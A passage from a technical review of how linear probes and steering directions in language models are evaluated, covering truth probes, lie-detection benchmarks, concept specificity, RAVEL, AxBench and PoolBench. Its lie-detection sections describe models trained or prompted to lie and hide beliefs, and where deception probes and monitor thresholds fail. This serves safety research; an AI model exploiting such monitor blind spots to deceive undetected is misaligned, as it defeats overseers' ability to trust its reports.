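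The result depends on the length of *t*_P. If each dimension varies independently and normally within each group, with a standard deviation of 1, the probe trained on affirmative statements has these AUROCs:

| Length of *t*_P | Affirmative test | Negated test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t*_P and leaves the direction (1, 0), which has an AUROC of 0.92 on either form. When *t*_P has length 1, this general probe does worse on affirmative statements than the probe that fails on negations (0.92 against 0.98). A benchmark with only affirmative statements would therefore rank the general probe lower, even though it also works on negations.

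Bürger and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Llama-3-8B when they tested on topics left out of training. Along *t*_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along *t*_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

They also removed both directions from the activations and trained a probe again on statements about cities. True and false city statements were still separable, but the new direction failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth, so a probe can score high on one topic without using the general direction.

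Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions may not be the whole structure. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports separate "is-true" and "is-false" directions that, on average across 16 models, are not exact opposites. They were less opposed for the probe that generalised better. A low score on a probe for truth is therefore not always evidence that the model represents the statement as false.

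### From simple statements to role play

Bürger and colleagues used their result to build a two-step classifier. It projects an activation onto *t*_G and onto a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to the two numbers. The second number is needed because the best threshold differs slightly between the forms. They trained this classifier and three others on simple English statements and tested them on held-out topics and on lies in role play:

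| Probe | New topics | Role play |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The two-step classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on the English originals. It performed about as well as logistic regression on two more varied collections of claims.

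The role play used 26 scenarios, each in a version with an incentive to lie and a version without. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent about insects, and the house has hidden termites in one version and no infestation in the other. Llama-3-8B denied any problem in both versions, in nearly the same words, so a reader could hardly detect the lie from the wording of the reply.

Logistic regression was the most accurate method on new topics but fell well behind in role play, the more distant test. The first author judged only 104 of the model's 208 role-play replies to be unambiguous lies or truthful replies. The top two methods in role play differ by three or four of these, which is too few to rank them.

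### Lie-detection benchmarks since 2025

Newer benchmarks put more weight on text that the model writes itself. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains lies and honest replies from open models. Some of the models lie because of a prompt and others because of their training. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the benchmark's main result is that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal.

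Goyal and colleagues trained their own probes on this dataset for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the improvement over reading the replies alone came from access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output. When they tested the probes on types of lie absent from training, adding layers did not always help, but larger probes still did better.

A lie detector can only be tested on real lies, but training a model to make a false claim may also make it believe the claim. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their false claims. If a model holds no such belief, its false statement is not a lie, and a detector that labels it honest is correct.

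Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One type reasons that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked that the belief also affects other tasks, such as choosing French word endings in a translation. For comparison, they built Varied Deception, a dataset of prompts that tell a model to lie about trivia it answers correctly when asked neutrally.

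They tested two activation probes, both trained separately for each model. The Apollo probe, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from simple facts completed under prompts that encourage honesty or deception. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The median results were:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
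|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the drop may come from tuning, since Cooney and colleagues chose each probe's layer and settings on validation texts from Varied Deception. The trained lies also differ from the prompted ones in both subject and origin. To separate these two differences, they prompted the original models to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe was still close to chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or prompting. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its loss on the trained models comes from the training.

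The probes should also be compared with asking the model directly. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, even though many had been fine-tuned to lie. Their best technique, asking a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

Testing a probe on deception can also change the concept being measured without the builder noticing. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without making a false statement. A probe for falsehood may be right to give a misleading but true statement a low score, so a benchmark should label falsehood and deception separately.

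### When two datasets share a method

Testing a probe on another dataset removes a confound only if that dataset doesn't contain it too. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which a model reaches the right answer despite an arithmetic error in its reasoning. The researchers trained probes to distinguish the final answers in these runs from those in ordinary correct runs. Probes trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the harder MATH500 problems.

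The transfer shows that the probes did not depend on the GSM8K problems. But GPT-5 wrote the errors for both datasets with the same method, so every positive example followed corrupted reasoning. The probes could be detecting traces of the corruption instead of the model's ability to recover from it. Phan and colleagues reply that activations differ between runs that recovered and runs that did not, although both contain corrupted reasoning. This shows that the activations contain information about recovery, but the original probe may still rely on the corruption. Scoring both kinds of run with that probe would test this.

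### Refitting the probe answers a different question

Some studies use several datasets but train a new probe on each. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from a model's activations on 100 pairs of contrasting sentences per concept. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which these activations are large and weakens the others. A direction with an average squared activation of σ gets the weight σ/(σ + α⁻²), where α is a setting. The average of all the weights is called the quota.

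They then measured how separable sentiment is at each layer in three public datasets: SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which contain film reviews, and TweetEval, which contains tweets. For each dataset, they trained a new logistic probe on the training split and tested it on the held-out split. The experiment therefore tests whether sentiment is separable in each dataset, but not whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

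The quota from the 100 pairs predicted which layers would separate sentiment best, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 across the three models and three datasets. This link may not be specific to sentiment. Activation vectors tend to be longer in later layers, which raises the quota for any set of sentences, and separability may also rise with depth. Computing the quota from 200 unrelated sentences would provide a control.

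Separability of the same concept can vary widely between datasets. For depression, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 on Reddit posts labelled by whether they came from a depression forum, where the topic reveals the label. It was only 0.60 to 0.64 on a clinical dataset that labels users instead of posts and keeps each user's posts together in either the training set or the test set.

One could turn the sentiment experiment into a transfer test by scoring all three public datasets with the difference of means from the 100 pairs. Transfer between SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes would be weaker evidence, because both datasets draw on the same collection of reviews. Sentences that occur in both should be removed first.

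### The train-by-test matrix

A train-by-test matrix reports transfer in full. It has a row for each training set and a column for each test set, and each cell gives the AUROC and accuracy. The diagonal cells give scores on held-out texts from the same dataset the probe was trained on. The conceptor study measured only these diagonal scores.

The two-dimensional example can supply a small matrix. Let *t*_P have length 1, and add affirmative statements from another corpus whose activations are all shifted by (2, 2), perhaps because the style is different. With balanced classes and a threshold fixed in training, the results are:

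| Trained on | Affirmative | Negated | Other corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.98 / 92% | 0.50 / 50% | 0.98 / 54% |
| Negated | 0.50 / 50% | 0.98 / 92% | 0.50 / 50% |
| Other corpus | 0.98 / 54% | 0.50 / 50% | 0.98 / 92% |
| Affirmative and negated | 0.92 / 84% | 0.92 / 84% | 0.92 / 58% |

The diagonal cell in each column gives the score of a probe trained and tested on the same dataset, and is the baseline for the other cells in that column. If the diagonal score is high and another score in the column is low, the concept is separable in the test dataset, but along a different direction from the one the other probe learned. If both scores are low, the labels may be poor or the activations may not separate the concept in those texts.

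The builder should choose the layer and all settings without using the other datasets, and report the number of texts per class for each column. An average over the matrix should exclude the diagonal, where the probe is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, because those scores would hide poor transfer.

### A shifted threshold or a wrong direction

The first row of the matrix shows two different failures. On the other corpus, AUROC stays at 0.98 but accuracy falls to 54 per cent. The probe still ranks true statements above false ones, but nearly all statements, true and false, now score above the threshold. Resetting the threshold with a few labelled texts from the new corpus restores accuracy. On negated statements, both measures fall to chance, and changing the threshold can't help because the probe's direction doesn't separate true statements from false ones.

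When positives score higher than negatives throughout the range, any threshold flags at least as large a share of positives as of negatives, so accuracy on balanced classes can't fall below 50 per cent. A shifted threshold therefore can't be the only cause of the 37.3 per cent accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated facts, about half of which were true.

Centring each test set on its own average can hide a shift, and it removes the shift of (2, 2) in the example. Marks and Tegmark centred their data and used probes without an offset because they were interested in the direction. A monitor that scores one text at a time has no test-set average to subtract, so its builder needs to test it with the offset fixed in advance.

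The lie-detection results show both weaker ranking and a poorly placed threshold. On trained lies, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes have the same median AUROC of 0.75. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the best possible balanced accuracy would be about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe reaches 0.65, so most of its loss comes from weaker ranking. The Apollo probe reaches only 0.52, so its threshold lowers its accuracy by about another 0.16.

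That threshold may not have shifted. Cooney and colleagues set it to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. With an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest replies catches only about 9 per cent of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Reporting the share of honest replies flagged on each dataset would show whether the threshold is strict or has shifted, because that share stays near 1 per cent unless the scores have moved.

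A mistake in setting the threshold can also distort the original result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, found an error in the released code that sets the threshold, and measured 73.2 per cent after correcting it.

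## Testing whether the direction is specific and whether the model uses it

A probe for positive sentiment could rank film reviews correctly in every corpus and still score scientific texts higher than news reports, whatever their sentiment. Its AUROC would not detect this, because AUROC compares only texts that show the concept with texts that don't. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the model uses the direction. The builder tests specificity by scoring each probe on other concepts, and tests whether the model uses the direction by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

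### Scoring each probe on other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which every sentence has labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A program generated the sentences at random from a grammar with fixed patterns and word lists. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

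They trained a linear probe for each of the 11 values on middle-layer activations from two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested every probe on every value. The result is a cross-concept matrix, with a row for each probe and a column for each value. The table shows part of an ideal matrix. It gives the AUROCs of perfect probes that answer only yes or no, when the values of each concept are equally common and the concepts are independent:

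| Probe | Positive | Negative | Science | News | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Science | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Past | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A specific probe scores close to 1 on its own value and close to 0.5 on other concepts. It should score below 0.5 on other values of its own concept, because a sentence can have only one value of that concept. For example, the positive-sentiment probe labels every negative sentence as not positive and half of the other sentences as positive, so a negative sentence never scores higher than any of the others and ties with half of them.

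Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy instead of AUROC and found the same pattern. Their probes were almost perfect on their own values and at chance on the other concepts. But these concepts are easy to tell apart and the sentences come from a single grammar, so probes for abstract concepts in natural text may be less specific.

The test texts must also combine the concepts evenly. Suppose half the texts are about science, and 80 per cent of the science texts are positive but only 20 per cent of the others are. A perfect science probe then has an AUROC of 0.80 for positive sentiment, even though it detects only science.

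### When two concepts occur together in training

To see how such correlations affect training, Mueller and colleagues oversampled training sentences that were both scientific and positive, but kept the concepts independent in the test set. They measured how strongly each probe's output correlated with the true label. The average over the concepts stayed steady until the correlation between the two values in the training data reached about 0.5, and dropped sharply once that correlation reached 0.9. Correlating past tense with passive voice gave similar results.

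If each of two concepts applies to half the texts, a correlation of 0.5 means that their labels agree in 75 per cent of texts, and a correlation of 0.9 means 95 per cent. A small example shows how this changes a concept direction. Let concept A set the first dimension of the activation to 1 or −1, let concept B do the same to the second, and add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. If the labels have a correlation of *r*, the positives and negatives for A also differ in B, and the difference of means for A points along (1, *r*). Fisher's discriminant points along (1, *r*/(2 − *r*²)), which leans less towards B. On test texts where the concepts are independent, the AUROCs are:

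| Correlation in training | Difference of means, on A | On B | Fisher's discriminant, on A | On B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

At a correlation of 0.9, both directions detect B nearly as well as they detect A. On an ordinary held-out split, which has the same correlation as the training set, the difference of means would score 0.96 on A instead of 0.81.

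### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

Mueller and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to test whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each value, they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with it and set that latent to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the final layer measured how the log odds of every value changed. Steering towards science should make science more likely and the other domains less likely, without affecting voice, tense or sentiment.

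Steering made the intended values more likely, but it also changed many unrelated ones. The selectivity of a latent is the change in its own value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. If steering towards science raised the log odds of science by 3 and shifted each of the seven voice, tense and sentiment values by 1, the selectivity would be 3/7, or 0.43. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation in training.

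Steering changed several concepts, although most latents predicted only one in correlational measures. Interactions between latents could not explain this, because steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Each latent must therefore have changed several concepts by itself.

The researchers steered with SAE directions rather than the linear probes with the clean matrix, so the experiment doesn't show how selectively those probes would steer. They also steered only one latent per value, although recovering a concept well usually took about ten. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity.

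### Changing one attribute of a city

Setting a latent to five times its maximum creates activations that the model may never produce on its own. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by copying activation values from one text to another. It covers five types of entity, each with several attributes. For example, each of its 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The method under test must find a feature, such as a direction or a subspace of the activation, that contains one attribute and none of the others.

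Suppose a method proposes a feature for the continent. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value at "Paris" with the one from Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

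The Cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute for which the answer changes to that of the other city. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. The results for one pair of cities might look like this:

| Attribute of Paris | Correct result | Answer after replacement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Asia | Yes |
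| Country | France | France | Yes |
| Language | French | French | Yes |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | Yes |
| Longitude | 2 | 140 | No |
| Time zone | Paris | Tokyo | No |

Here Cause is 1/1 = 1 and Iso is 3/5 = 0.6. The overall score is their average, 0.8.

If the model answers every prompt correctly beforehand, an intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for an overall score of 50 per cent. Researchers should therefore report both parts. The overall scores for Llama2-7B, using the best layer for each method, were:

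| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task version of the same | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The linear adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict. Distributed alignment search instead trains the subspace on interventions, so that swapping its contents produces the desired answer. The multi-task version also trains it to leave the other answers unchanged. Both versions of distributed alignment search have an advantage because they train on the operation that the benchmark scores, but the advantage held on entities and prompts that were not in the training data. The subspace that best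 predicts an attribute was apparently not the best one for changing it.

All five supervised methods failed to separate some pairs of attributes, such as country and language. If changing the country makes the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, it is reasonable for the model to answer that people there speak Japanese, so the failure need not be a fault in the feature. A similar test should include at least some control attributes that don't follow from the one being changed.

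Later, *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the city test to SAEs by learning which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used replacements from other inputs in tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Distributed alignment search again did best, while SAE latents did no better than the original activation dimensions.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

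In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored detection and steering separately for the same concepts. They took 500 concept descriptions from a public list of labels for SAE latents. For each concept's positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen instructions in a way that included the concept. For the negative examples, the model to be steered answered other instructions without mentioning the concept. Each concept had 144 training texts.

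The test set also had hard negatives, which were texts GPT-4o-mini wrote using a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative could be about a bank that lends money.

For steering, the models answered ten new instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The score combines the three ratings that MAXBENCH later adopted (concept, instruction and fluency) and runs from 0 to 2. These are the averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

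| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The first three methods did not differ significantly in detection, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the positive texts. The two SAE rows are the clearest evidence that better separation does not necessarily improve steering. Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

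The detection scores are little evidence of what the activations add beyond the text. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in generated text. Different models wrote the positives and the ordinary negatives, so some of these biases may reflect which model wrote the text rather than the concept. The paper also describes token scores as pooled by maximum in one place and by mean in another.

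### Weak steering in PoolBench

Agarwal used PoolBench to compare separability with steering for the 19 pooling rules. A fine-tuned BERT classifier counted the tokens that showed the concept in text generated with and without steering. The steering score is

(concept tokens with steering − concept tokens without) / total tokens

so a score of 0.05 means five extra concept tokens per hundred. The rules that ranked second and third by AUROC, which select or weight tokens using attention, had steering scores near or below zero in Llama and Gemma. Plain averaging was more consistent across the two measures.

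Most pooling rules had average steering scores within 0.05 of zero, and the differences between rules were only 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal considers barely distinguishable from noise in the generated text. PoolBench therefore shows that most of its directions steered weakly, but it can't establish which pooling rule steers best or that good separation harms steering.

To measure specificity, Agarwal divided the increase in a neighbouring concept by the increase in the target concept. Only four of the 17 concepts changed enough to give a meaningful ratio. Their ratios were mostly close to or below 1, which Agarwal interprets as reasonably specific steering. But a ratio of 1 means the neighbour increased as much as the target, so only ratios well below 1 support that interpretation.

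### Evidence that separability predicts steering

Other experiments have found a close link between the two. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, steered six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖*m*₊ − *m*₋‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

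They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grew as they increased the steering strength. The correlation between the two measures was 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar link for *d*′ over 36 datasets. Its explanation is that adding the same vector to every activation moves most negatives across the boundary if the classes form two compact groups, but not if they overlap.

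Vector length could explain part of the correlation. The steering vector is usually the difference of means at its full length, so classes that are further apart are also steered more strongly at the same setting. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because a second measure that uses only the angles between individual pairs and the steering vector had correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much of the correlation remains.

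These results are compatible with those of AxBench. Bhattarai and Alhanai always steered with the difference of means and compared datasets and layers, whereas Wu and colleagues compared different directions for the same concepts. Separation may indicate where the difference of means will steer well, even if we can't use AUROC to tell which of two directions steers better. The studies also measured different outputs, and shifting a model's preference between two given answers is easier than making it write fluent text about a concept.

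### What a failed intervention means

If changing a direction has no effect on the output, the model may not use the concept in that task. Testing this requires a task that the model can do and whose right answer depends on the concept. GPT-2 Small, one of the models in *MIB*, answered none of the benchmark's addition problems correctly, so changing how it represents a number could not reveal how it adds.

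The direction may also be wrong even when the model uses the concept. Suppose a model stores a concept in two dimensions, but later layers use only the second, which is noisier. A probe will rely mostly on the first dimension because it separates the classes better, but changing that dimension won't affect the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the SAE latents that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

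*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a related explanation. It approximates a steering vector's effect by passing the vector through the model's final matrix. Under this approximation, a direction that separates the classes won't steer the model if it barely changes the scores of the relevant tokens. Although the approximation ignores the layers in between, the paper's measure of how accessible a concept is to the output was predictive across models. Values computed on Gemma predicted steering effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, so a builder could screen concepts on one model before steering another.

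Noise in the training texts can also give a wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known concept direction and found that the difference of means matched it more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Poor separation is therefore a reason to suspect the direction before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

The place and strength of the intervention matter too. Huang and colleagues replaced activations only at the last token of the entity's name. In a late layer, attention may already have copied the city's attributes to later tokens, and replacing the activation at the name would then have no effect. A small change may be too weak to notice, while a large one damages the text. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well, and when the steering was applied in earlier layers,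 the concept became less evident beyond a certain strength.

Finally, the output measure may miss a real change. Counting concept tokens, as PoolBench does, works better for toxic words than for an academic tone, which can depend on the structure of a whole passage. The simplest check is to prompt the model to show the concept and score the output the same way. In AxBench, prompting scored 0.894 under the same ratings that gave the linear probe 0.098, so the ratings could detect the concept and the models could produce it. PoolBench has no such comparison. Agarwal attributes its weak steering to a limit in how the models represent the concepts, but an insensitive measure could have produced the same scores.

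### When the aim is only to monitor

Decodability may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor a model, because a monitor has to recognise the concept but does not need a direction that alters the output when changed. AxBench supports this view. The difference of means detected concepts slightly better than a language model that read the text (0.942 against 0.929), despite its poor steering score.

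A monitor still needs to be specific, because if it also responds to neighbouring concepts it raises false alarms, which can make up a large share of its detections when the concept is rare. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1 per cent of the texts positive, the F1 score of the difference of means at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.92 to 0.71. The monitor should also do better than a classifier that uses only the text, since one based on word counts came close to the best AUROC.

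A direction that the model uses is also preferable for monitoring. If the output doesn't depend on a direction, further training could change what the direction represents without visibly changing behaviour, and the monitor would fail unnoticed. This is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to retest a monitor on labelled texts whenever its model changes.
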